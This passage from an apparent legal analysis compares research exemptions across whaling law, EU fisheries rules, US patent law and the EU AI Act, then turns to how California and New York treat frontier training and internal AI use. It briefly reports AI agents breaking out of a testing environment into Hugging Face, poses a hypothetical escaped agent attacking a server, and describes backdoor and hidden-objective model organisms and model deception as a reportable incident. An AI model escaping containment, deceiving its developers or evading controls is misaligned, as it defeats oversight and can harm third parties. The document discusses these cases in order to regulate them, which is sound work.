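Under this test, the motives of individual officials did not decide whether the programme qualified for the exemption. The Court observed that states often pursue several goals with one policy, so the research could still qualify if an official also wanted to keep whalers in work. But the research objectives alone had to justify the number of whales killed. Japan could spend the proceeds from the meat on research, but it could not raise money by killing more whales than the research reasonably needed. Under a sole-purpose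 test like the AI Act's, Japan might have lost the exemption as soon as Australia proved a second aim.

### Why JARPA II failed

The Court examined seven features of the programme.

| Feature | What the Court found |
|---|---|
| Lethal methods | Some data, such as stomach contents, required dead whales, but Japan showed no study of whether other methods could reduce the killing |
| Scale | The minke target was about double JARPA's and Japan added two species, although the two programmes' objectives overlapped considerably |
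| Choice of sample sizes | Japan gave little explanation for the figure of 850 minke whales; by its own calculations, the fin and humpback samples were too small to be useful |
| Targets against catch | 853 minke whales in the first season but 103 in 2012–13; 18 fin whales in seven seasons; no humpback whales |
| Duration | No end date |
| Published output | Two peer-reviewed papers, after the killing of about 3,600 minke whales |
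| Cooperation | Japan's evidence of work with other institutions concerned JARPA, not JARPA II |

The gap between targets and catch was especially damaging to Japan's case. Japan blamed sabotage by protesters, a fire on its main ship and that ship's inability to haul larger whales aboard. It had spared the humpbacks at the request of the IWC's chair. These reasons do not suggest bad faith, but Japan never revised the plan. It had justified the larger minke target partly by its aim of modelling how several whale species compete for food, yet it kept that target while catching almost nothing but minke whales. It also said that smaller catches could still give useful results over a longer period, which made it harder to believe that the research had ever needed 850 minke whales.

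The publication record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Court accepted that the main results would come only after the first research periods, which were six years for minke whales and twelve for the other species. Still, the two papers used data from only nine whales, and neither addressed the programme's objectives.

Two statements suggested a financial motive. A paper Japan submitted to the Scientific Committee in 2007 called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary subcommittee that the Antarctic programme was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat", which he said people prized as sashimi. The Court used his statement only to answer Japan's argument that commercial whalers pursue valuable species while researchers also take others.

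By twelve votes to four, the Court held that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. It did not need to decide whether JARPA II was commercial, because it read the convention's bans as covering all whaling outside Article VIII except aboriginal subsistence whaling. Australia therefore did not have to prove a commercial purpose, which would have been much harder.

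### The dissenting judges

In a separate opinion, Judge Owada, a Japanese national, argued that the International Court of Justice should presume Japan's good faith unless Australia produced hard evidence against it. He thought judges were not qualified to assess how scientists design a programme. Judge Abraham objected that the words "for purposes of" necessarily concern a state's aims, which an objective test leaves out. He thought the Court had raised only doubts, and should have ruled against Japan only if the programme's methods clearly did not match its aims.

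Judges Bennouna and Yusuf argued that the bans covered only commercial whaling, and that the Court had not shown JARPA II to be commercial. Yusuf added that the Scientific Committee had recommended using the programme's data in its modelling of minke populations. Judge Xue, who agreed that the permits were invalid, wrote that flaws in design do not turn research into a commercial operation.

Abraham and Xue are right that a design test can condemn sincere scientists who plan badly. In whaling that seems acceptable, since a badly planned study kills whales needlessly whatever the scientists intended. Owada's worry about competence is less convincing, because the Court relied largely on inconsistencies in Japan's own account. Even Japan's independent expert, Lars Walløe, criticised the plan for fin whales. A judge can see without training in biology that data from one species cannot show how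 three species compete.

### Japan's redesigned programme

The Japanese government expressed its disappointment the same day, in *International Court of Justice (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), but ended JARPA II. It then designed a replacement, NEWREP-A, which the Fisheries Agency of Japan explained in *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice*, answering the Court's criticisms one by one. The new programme would last twelve years, with intermediate targets and a review after six. The agency had examined non-lethal methods, such as estimating a whale's age from DNA in a skin sample, and had prepared a backup plan for disrupted seasons. It also promised more peer-reviewed papers.

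NEWREP-A's target was 333 minke whales a year, well under half the old target but more than three times the 2012–13 catch. The judgment therefore reduced the number of whales Japan could justify killing, but its effect on the number actually killed is less clear.

An expert panel that reviewed the proposal in 2015 concluded that Japan had not demonstrated a need to kill whales for these objectives, according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015). In October, Japan withdrew its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about research on living resources of the sea, and it went ahead with the proposal that winter. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan pointed to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has its own rules for settling disputes. Australia therefore could not simply return to the Court and ask whether the new design was better.

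In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the whaling convention to resume commercial whaling (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest*, 2018). Commercial hunting in Japan's own waters was due to begin on 1 July 2019 (Government of Japan, *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC*, 2020). The Australian government welcomed the end of the Antarctic hunt but said it was "extremely disappointed" by the withdrawal (*Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling*, 2018).

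Japanese scientists still study Antarctic whales. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs* page lists a non-lethal survey of their abundance and stock structure. This suggests at least some of the earlier research could have been done without the hunt. It does not prove the research was a pretext, because Japan also lost the right to issue research permits when it left the convention. Kyodo Senpaku, the company that had supplied the ships for the research hunts, now whales commercially. Fukuoka Now's *Whaling Mother Ship Makes Hakata Port Debut* (2026) reported that the company brought its new factory ship to Hakata port in August 2026 to encourage local people to eat whale meat.

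### Electric fishing in the North Sea

The EU banned fishing with electric current in 1998. Dutch engineers nevertheless developed the pulse trawl, which uses short electric pulses to make sole cramp and rise from the seabed, so boats no longer need heavy chains to dig them out. From 2007, EU rules allowed each member state to fit pulse gear to up to 5% of its beam trawlers (boats that tow a net along the seabed) in the southern North Sea.

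The Netherlands issued 22 licences under this cap. It added 20 in 2010 under an exemption for scientific investigations, and another 42 in 2014 as a pilot project linked to new limits on throwing unwanted fish overboard. The total of 84 was nearly four times the number issued under the cap. The boats were ordinary commercial vessels that sold their catch.

The French campaign group BLOOM complained to the European Commission in 2017 that most of the licences were illegal. By its count, the 84 boats made up more than a quarter of the Dutch beam trawl fleet. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fish stocks, had already said that science did not justify so many licences. Comparing fishing gear takes a sample of boats using the new gear and some conventional boats, so the later licences look more like a way to convert the fleet than a way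 to do research.

The Dutch government and the industry replied that the licences had produced real data. Researchers found that pulse boats burned much less fuel, disturbed less of the seabed and threw back fewer fish. ICES concluded that the method did less damage to the ecosystem than conventional beam trawling for sole. Critics pointed to spinal injuries in some cod, and small-scale fishermen said that the pulse boats had emptied their grounds.

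The defence about data is sound, but it does not address whether the research needed so many boats. Research can produce true and useful findings from 84 boats when 20 would have been enough. In January 2018 the European Parliament voted to ban the method, and an EU law of 2019 ended it from 1 July 2021. The Netherlands challenged the ban, but the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in April 2021, holding that legislators have wide discretion and need not base their choice on scientific advice alone. The court did not have to decide whether the licences had been for research. The extra licences may well have damaged the case for the method by giving its opponents a reason to distrust the studies.

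### Patent law's narrow defence and its wide one

American patent law has two research defences. Judges created the first. In 1813 Justice Joseph Story wrote that legislators could not have meant to punish somebody who built a patented machine merely for "philosophical experiments", which then meant scientific ones.

*Madey v. Duke University* (2002) left little of this defence. The physicist John Madey had moved his laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke and owned two patents on equipment in it. After a dispute, Duke removed him as director and he resigned, but the university kept using the equipment. He sued, and Duke argued that its use was experimental.

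The Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, rejected the lower court's broad view of the defence and held that the defence protects only amusement, idle curiosity and strictly philosophical inquiry. Duke's non-profit status was not decisive, because research furthers a university's "legitimate business" of educating students, and also raises its prestige and attracts grants. On this reasoning, hardly any professional scientist can use the defence.

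The practical effect seems to have been small, because patent holders rarely sue universities. In a survey published in 2005, John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen found that about 1% of academic biomedical researchers had delayed a project because of somebody else's patent.

Congress created the second defence in 1984, after the Federal Circuit ruled that the generic drug maker Bolar infringed a patent by testing its copy of a sleeping pill before the patent expired. Without such tests, a generic maker could not apply for approval in time, and the patent holder would keep its monopoly for years longer than the law intended. The new law protects uses "reasonably related" to producing information for a drug regulator. In return, drug companies could extend their patents to recover some of the time lost to testing and review.

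The Supreme Court read this defence broadly in *Merck v. Integra* (2005). The German company Merck KGaA, which is separate from the American Merck, had paid the Scripps Research Institute to study compounds that block the growth of blood vessels feeding tumours. Integra owned patents on related compounds, and a jury awarded it $15 million. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the appeal ruling in Integra's favour. It held that the defence covers laboratory and animal experiments, even on compounds that never reach a regulator, if the researcher reasonably believes that the compound might work and that the experiment would produce information relevant to a regulator.

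The defence protects work on a product but not basic research done without a particular drug in mind. This is the opposite of the AI Act's exemption for scientific research. The defence has been hard to turn into a loophole because a company that sells the drug before the patent expires still infringes.

Yew and colleagues cite defendants' attempts to use the judge-made patent defence for revenue-earning work as a precedent for misuse of the AI Act's research exemption. But those defendants lost, so the cases show judges preventing such misuse, though the rulings also left universities open to infringement claims.

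### Comparing motive, design and business

| Test | Evidence it needs | Whom it wrongly exempts | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive: why is the organisation doing this? | Internal documents and testimony | Those who keep their real aims out of writing | Researchers whose sponsors also hope for profit |
| Design: does the work fit its stated aim? | A research plan, its scale, results and revisions | Those who run a sound study for another reason | Sincere researchers who plan badly |
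| Business: does the work further what the institution does? | Public facts about its activities and funding | Hardly anybody | Almost all professional researchers |

The business test is the easiest to apply, but it treats a university like a company, so it would be useless in a law meant to protect science.

Choosing between a test of motive and a test of design is harder, as the drug trials described earlier show. A design test would have exposed Parke-Davis's poorly designed study of Neurontin, but Merck's ADVANTAGE trial would probably have passed, because only internal documents revealed its marketing aim. An authority that tests motive usually needs evidence from a lawsuit, a leak or a whistleblower, or the power to search a company's files.

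A design test requires documents that a genuine research team should already have. It also limits what an organisation can gain by pretending, because research that must be reasonable in scale leaves less room for profit. Its weakness is that the organisation states its own objective. Japan's aim of monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem seemed to justify whaling indefinitely, and a company could just as easily say it is studying what large models can do. The International Court of Justice partly overcame this by comparing the plan with the catch over several seasons and asking why Japan had not changed the plan.

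The two tests can be combined, with design as the normal check and motive as a second check where documents exist. The EDPB's six factors for the GDPR partly do this, since they cover both a study's method and the independence of those who run it.

For an unreleased AI model, scale would mean how much the model is used. An authority could ask whether the stated research needed as many staff as were using the model, and whether the company revised its research plan when staff began using the model for ordinary work. To do this, the authority would need a plan written before the work began. Japan had to submit one to the IWC, but a company that relies on Article 2(6) of the AI Act does not have to write one.

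## Whether a frontier training run can count as research under EU law

A company that trains a frontier model rarely has to claim a scientific purpose, because the AI Act treats the run as product development and does not regulate it before the model's release. This follows partly from Article 2(8) and partly from the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63). Such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many other systems, but the definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model in training is therefore not yet a general-purpose model in the legal sense, however much computation has gone into it.

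The AI Act's research exception does not depend on motive or size. Recital 97 describes it more narrowly, as covering models whose sole purpose before release is research, development and prototyping, but the word "sole" is missing from the article itself. If a court read that word into the article, a company would lose the exception once its staff used the model for ordinary work. Even then, the Act's duties would apply only if the company had placed the model on the market. Most of the dispute is about whether a company can do that with a model it uses only internally.

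### How the duties reach back over development

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) seem at first to contradict the definition. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the "large pre-training run", the long computation on a large amount of data that gives the model its general abilities. The lifecycle includes everything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, but not the smaller experimental runs that come before the large one.

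The two rules are compatible because Article 3(63) determines when the duties begin, and the duties then cover the model's whole lifecycle. A company that starts selling a model in October has to document how it trained the model in March. Its copyright policy must also cover the whole lifecycle, so a company that ignored photographers' opt-outs while collecting data cannot correct this by adopting a policy on the day of release. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must assess and reduce the risks throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough checks before key decisions.

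A company might object that Article 2(8) exempts development before release, so nobody can punish it for what it failed to do then. The Commission's best reply is that Article 55, which sets the duties for models with systemic risk, expressly covers risks from a model's development. It could also say it is punishing the release of a model whose risks nobody had assessed, not the training. That argument seems sound when the company lacks records or skipped an assessment. It is less convincing when the complaint is about, say, weak security during training that the company fixed before release.

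The lifecycle also limits the exemption after release. According to the European Commission, later development by the same provider, from the same pre-training run, does not create a new general-purpose model. If a company releases a model and then spends six months improving it in-house through further training, the Commission would regard the improved version as the model already on the market. The company therefore could not treat it as new, exempt research, which would require a new pre-training run.

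### The thresholds and the duty to notify

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indication. A model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech does not count.

This threshold helps academic researchers, because a university that stays below it usually has no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model, and it does not have to prove that its purpose is research. The Commission changed the figure it first proposed because several of its example models below 10^23 operations came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research, and it considered such models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

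The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations presents systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or "it becomes known that it will". Companies reserve their chips long before a training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total number of operations before they start. The notice is short and contains the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the company reached it. A provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot rely on its safeguards to show that the model presents no systemic risk.

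This duty to notify applies well before release, and the timing is hard to dispute because Article 52 itself sets it. But the duty binds only a "provider", which under the Act means a developer that places its model on the market, so the Commission refers to companies that train a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. A company that says it has no plans to release a model can argue that it doesn't have to notify. The Commission would then have to judge the company's intentions, which a stage test is supposed to avoid. If the company later decided to sell, it would have to notify at that point, and if it had planned to sell all along, it would risk a fine.

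#### Which computation counts as research

To apply the 10^25 threshold, a company has to separate computation that trains the model from computation that it spends on research. The European Commission counts all computation that contributed to the model's abilities. If a company generates 100 private samples of artificial data and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It does not have to count evaluations, failed experiments whose results it discards, or exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training methods, because such projects improve the model only through "lessons learnt by humans".

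This definition of research is unusually practical because it depends on where the results of a computation went, which a company's own logs should show, and not on why somebody ran it. But the phrase about humans may become hard to apply. If an AI agent runs the experiments, draws the conclusions and rewrites the training code itself, it is unclear whether any human has learnt what the experiments showed.

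Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, is a bigger weakness. The company does not have to count the larger model's training toward the smaller model's total, so it could train a very large model only for internal use and sell a distilled version that stays below 10^25. But the threshold is only a presumption, so the Commission can still designate the smaller model if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission also interprets "model" broadly, partly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it might treat both as a single model.

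### What the AI Office can do before release

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that would do this had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

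The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, who represents providers of general-purpose AI models, writes from experience in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative before the requests.

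These powers are much weaker against a model that a company keeps to itself. They apply to providers, so a company that denies being the provider of an unreleased model could contest a request to evaluate it. An order to withdraw a model also has no effect if the model was never on the market. The AI Office may not know that such a model exists. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be its most likely source on unreleased models.

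### Pistillo's case for covering internal use

Apollo Research defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. Its legal summary, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), calls the Act's application to internally deployed models an open question but finds the case for it stronger than the case against. Pistillo, who wrote the full analysis, starts with AI systems, meaning models together with the software and tools people need to use them.

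The Act applies to providers that put systems into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying them "for own use in the Union". The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. If the company built the system for its staff, staff use is the system's intended purpose. This argument is hard to answer because it rests on the wording of the articles.

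Treating a company's internal use of a coding assistant as putting an AI system into service achieves little on its own. The Act imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems, and a coding assistant for engineers is not one. The duties that matter for a frontier model, such as assessing systemic risks, protecting the weights and reporting serious incidents, apply to models rather than systems. Article 2(1) covers providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models and does not mention putting them into service. A company could therefore accept that its internal coding system is covered and still deny that the model inside it is.

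One of Pistillo's two proposals for closing this gap is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act defines it as making a model available for use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and the EU's regulation on deforestation, which uses a similar phrase, includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. Giving staff a model could then count as placing it on the market. Pistillo doubts this reading, and with reason. It would leave almost no difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service, and few people would say that a tool had reached the market because its maker's employees use it.

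The better argument comes from recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff need an interface to use a model, and an agent that writes code or runs experiments also needs access to files, computers and networks. Nearly every internal model useful enough to matter will therefore be part of a system. Only a model that researchers examine directly, without building it into anything, would fall outside the recital.

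Pistillo adds that it would be perverse for the Act to cover internal systems but not the general-purpose models in them, because a company would then have duties for a system built on a weak, specialised model but could escape them for one built on its most capable model.

### The arguments against

The argument's weakest point is its dependence on recital 97. The *Nilsson* judgment established that a recital cannot override an article. A recital can clarify an undefined term, but Article 3(9) defines "placing on the market", so a court would have to decide whether recital 97 explains that definition or extends it.

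The recital also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a note. The duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for offering a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exception overrides the sentence about models built into systems.

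The Commission applied the same idea in its guidelines. Its examples of placing a model on the market include the internal uses that fall outside this exception, which are those essential to what the company offers others and those that affect people's rights in the EU. Pistillo cites this in support of coverage, and it shows that a model can be on the market without any customer having access to it. But the examples include only some internal uses. A model that answers customers' support requests is probably essential to a service, and one that sorts job applications affects the applicants' rights, but one that summarises staff meetings does neither.

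Writing software is the difficult case, and probably the most common one in an AI company. On a strict interpretation, a process is essential only if the company could not offer its product without it. A company can always say its engineers could write the code themselves, though this becomes less believable as companies rely more on AI. A looser interpretation would count a process as essential if the product substantially depends on it, which would cover most large-scale coding at these companies.

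Some of the model rules make little sense for a model that only its developer can use. A provider has to document its model for the companies that build on it, but no companies build on an internal model. It also has to publish a summary of its training data, which would reveal the existence of a model it may want to keep secret. This suggests that the legislators were thinking mainly of models that companies supply to others. But the duties to assess risks and secure the weights make as much sense for a model used by a thousand employees as for one used by a thousand customers.

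The easiest way for a developer to avoid the Act may be to keep an unreleased model out of its European offices. The largest developers are American, and Article 3(11) covers own use "in the Union", so they could argue that they have put nothing into service there. Pistillo replies that under Article 2(1)(c) the Act also applies to foreign providers when people in the EU use a system's output, for example when European staff use research that an internal system produced in California. That rule concerns systems, however, so it remains unclear whether the model is covered too. The rule would also be difficult to limit, because if code counts as output, almost any product that an internal model helped to write could bring the model's developer under the Act once Europeans use the product.

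### What Article 2(6) could still exempt

If internal use does fall under the Act, a company that wants an exemption has to rely on Article 2(6), which requires that scientific research be the sole purpose of both development and use. Pistillo borrows two criteria from REACH, scale and purpose, to identify which internal models qualify.

Among his clearest examples are the model organisms mentioned earlier. In one experiment, researchers trained models with a hidden "backdoor" (a trigger that makes the model misbehave) and then checked whether safety training removed it. In another, they trained models on narrowly harmful data to see whether they would misbehave more widely. A third team gave a model a hidden objective so that others could practise finding it. These projects were laboratory-scale, and nobody would want to sell the results. Work that makes the company's models more capable,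 or its training cheaper, falls on the other side of the line.

A frontier training run fails both criteria. It is the AI industry's equivalent of full-scale production, and its purpose is to create a more capable model. Few companies would pay for such a run unless they planned to sell the model or use it throughout the business.

Scale alone should not decide whether a training run counts as research, since some scientific projects are as large as the Large Hadron Collider. Pistillo adds that the most advanced AI models might support projects of that size, and that the GDPR does not mention scale when it describes scientific research. Suppose a group of European universities trained a model with 10^26 operations solely to study how cells work. The training run would meet the purpose criterion and fail the scale criterion, yet most people would call it science.

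The requirement of controlled conditions in REACH is a better guide than the tonnage limit. The EU chemicals agency's guidance describes these conditions as measures that limit people's exposure to the substance, such as allowing only qualified staff to handle it. For an AI model, they could include isolated computers, a short list of users and protection against copying the weights. A project of any size could meet or fail this condition. The universities would have a good claim if they kept their model on a closed network, but OpenAI could not have made that claim for the agents that left its testing environment. However, Article 2(6) mentions neither controlled conditions nor scale, so the Commission or a court could treat controlled conditions as evidence of genuine research but probably could not require them.

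### Models that do AI research

A company might use an internal model to help design, train and test its successor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. This work is research in the ordinary sense, and a company could argue that an agent built only for such work fits the exemption in Article 2(6) better than any chatbot.

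That would give the widest exemption to one of the uses that worry safety researchers most. They fear that models which improve their successors could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the result. Recital 110 lists models "training other models" among the sources of systemic risk. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, likewise lists the ability to automate AI research. Its signatories promise to tell the AI Office how they have used a model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. None of this would make sense if such use were exempt as science.

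Pistillo treats work on more capable models, products or training methods as product-oriented. An agent that tunes the next commercial model would therefore not qualify for the research exemption, but one that only looks for hidden objectives in small test models might. The division is still unclear, as he admits, because theoretical findings can end up in products.

An authority could judge the agent's purpose by how its results are used. If engineers regularly add them to the code that trains commercial models, the research is product-oriented, however the project is described. A single unexpected discovery would not make the earlier work product-oriented, but any later work that used the agent in the same way would be.

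Developers already treat internal use as a separate decision from training and release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in November that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, as an experiment. He also said it would wait at least six weeks before starting to pre-train its next model, and pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Of these three steps, only release clearly triggers the full duties under the AI Act.

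The time between internal use and release is usually short for a model intended for customers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated in a May 2026 report quoted by Pistillo that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. The average is a poor guide to models that a developer decides never to sell, and a pause on releases could lengthen the gap.

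### One training run under two readings

Suppose an American company with an office in Paris plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations, 30 times the threshold for systemic risk, and sell it in the EU. Under the narrow reading, the model is on the market only once somebody outside the company can use it, and until then the company's only duty is early notification. Under the wide reading, the model is also on the market if staff in the EU use a system built on it, and the duties on systemic risk begin when the training run passes 10^25 operations.

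The wide reading combines Pistillo's argument with a passage in the European Commission's guidelines. Under that passage, a provider must comply with the duties for systemic risk from the moment its model meets the condition for that category. Read literally, the passage means these duties can begin in the middle of training.

| Point in the project | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
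| Planning | Notify the Commission that the run will pass 10^25 | The same, even if the company plans to use the model only in-house |
| Training | No further duties yet, but the company will need records of the run when it sells | From 10^25 operations: assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| Testing | No further duties yet | As during training |
| Use by staff, including in Paris | No duties for the model; few or none for a coding system | All the duties of a provider, unless Article 2(6) or the exception for internal processes applies |
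| Sale | All the duties of a provider, covering the whole lifecycle | The same duties continue, now with customers to inform |

The company estimates the run's total compute before training begins. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.9 × 10^26 floating-point operations. Even the low end is so far above the threshold that the company has little chance of arguing successfully that its model is not among the most advanced. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of settling on the plan.

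If the run lasts 90 days at a steady speed, it passes 10^23 operations after about 43 minutes and 10^25 on the third day, so under the wide reading the duties on systemic risk apply for almost the whole run. A company defending the narrow reading would cite Article 2(8) and the definition in Article 3(63), and on their wording it has the better argument. But if it has signed the Code of Practice, it has promised to assess risks during development anyway, and to continue only if it finds them acceptable.

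Suppose an agent based on the model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's server. The Commission counts cyberattacks related to a model as serious incidents, so under the wide reading the model's developer must report this without undue delay. Under the narrow reading, the developer does not have to report it yet. Once the model goes on sale, the incident belongs in the risk assessment, because testing is part of the lifecycle, but by then the AI Office can no longer help to contain the damage.

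The company then gives the model to its staff for three months. Engineers in Paris use it to maintain the company's existing chatbot, and researchers in California use it to plan the next training run. The chatbot work probably counts as essential to a service, so the company's duties for the model apply if the Commission's view is right. It is less clear whether the research alone would trigger them. If the company ended the Paris office's access, the Commission would have to rely on the use of the model's output in the EU, which is a weaker basis.

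Once the company sells the model, it has the same duties under both readings, and it must also document the model for its customers. If it keeps improving the model from the same pre-training run, staff who try the new version are using a model that is already on the market, so there is no new exempt period even under the narrow reading.

The result is very different if the company decides after testing to keep the model for itself. Under the narrow reading, it has no duties for the model at any stage, and it would not even have had to notify the Commission if it had never planned a sale. Under the wide reading, it has nearly the same duties as a seller, including the awkward duty to publish a summary of its training data. A compromise would apply the duties on notification, risk, security and incidents from the first use by staff, and leave the public summary and the documents for customers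 until release. Legislators could do this with a short amendment that names internal use, as California's law already does. Until then, the Commission can act on its own interpretation, but a company with a valuable unreleased model has a strong incentive to challenge that interpretation in court.

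## How AI laws outside the EU treat research and frontier training

California's law mentions internal use because its duties start when a company trains a very large model, even if no one outside the company ever uses it. New York copied most of that law and added an exemption for universities. China's rules on generative AI apply once a service is offered to the public. A Council of Europe convention exempts early research unless testing could interfere with people's rights.

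### California: duties that begin with training

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The law counts the computation a developer "has used, or intends to use", so a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run intended to pass the threshold.

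A model's computation total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes. This leaves some doubt about whether the law covers a university that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it on a few machines. The university is probably not covered, because a frontier developer must itself have used the required amount of computation.

The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human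 oversight, or evading control.

Parts of the framework cover unreleased models. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

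California legislators had planned to make developers publish their risk assessments for internal models. In September 2025 they dropped this requirement and made the summaries confidential to meet opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The summaries resemble the confidential notice that AI law could borrow from drug trials, but they cover only risk, so the company does not have to tell the state who uses the model or for what.

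The committee called the bill "very light-touch" because it sets no standards for the assessments. A company that never assessed internal use would have nothing to summarise. But its framework has to cover internal use, and breaking that framework can cost the company up to $1 million per violation.

#### Is there a research exemption?

SB 53 has no exemption for research and none for universities, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes in comparing California's law with New York's. Two of SB 53's definitions do protect some research, though.

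Under the definition of "deploy", a company may give a model to outsiders "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it without having to publish the transparency report required for a release. "Primary" is looser than the EU's "sole". A company could supply a model to 40 partner firms, describe their work as evaluation and also earn some money from it. It would gain little, though, because the exclusion postpones only the report. The framework and the summaries on internal use would still be due.

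A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers can therefore build deceptive model organisms without reporting each success.

The other kinds of incident all require actual harm, such as an injury, because legislators narrowed several categories while amending the bill. The harm requirement probably excludes some research accidents. Nobody seems to have been hurt when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, so under California's definition OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in the way described above.

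#### Companies without revenue

The revenue threshold could work as an unintended research exemption. A company that does only research may have billions of dollars from investors and almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product to sell. If such a company trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect the law's protections for whistleblowers. It would not need a framework or have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. The clause on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers, so the state could not use it to fine the company, even for hiding an incident.

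The rule on affiliates stops a company like Google from shielding a laboratory by putting it in a subsidiary, but an investor that does not control a laboratory is not its affiliate. The legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a good reason to spare a start-up that builds on other companies' models, but not a company that can pay for a frontier training run.

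The state can still correct this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definitions so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers. It could suggest counting investment or spending on computation as well as revenue.

### New York: an exemption for universities

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the whole text with one that takes its duties on internal use and most of its definitions from California law.

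New York is stricter on some points. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident, fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and a company needs the state's agreement to set its own schedule for the summaries on internal use. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, so a company has to identify itself before it trains. The statement lists its offices, main owners and contacts, but not its models. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened the portal in November and that a law in Illinois, SB 315, will follow in 2027.

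Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426* reproduces the Act's research exemption, which covers New York's accredited universities and colleges "to the extent" that they are "engaging in academic research" on AI models. A company laboratory cannot use this exemption, however scientific its work is, whereas anyone can use the one in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act. A university that also does commercial work loses the exemption only for that work. The EU's "sole purpose" test would not allow this split.

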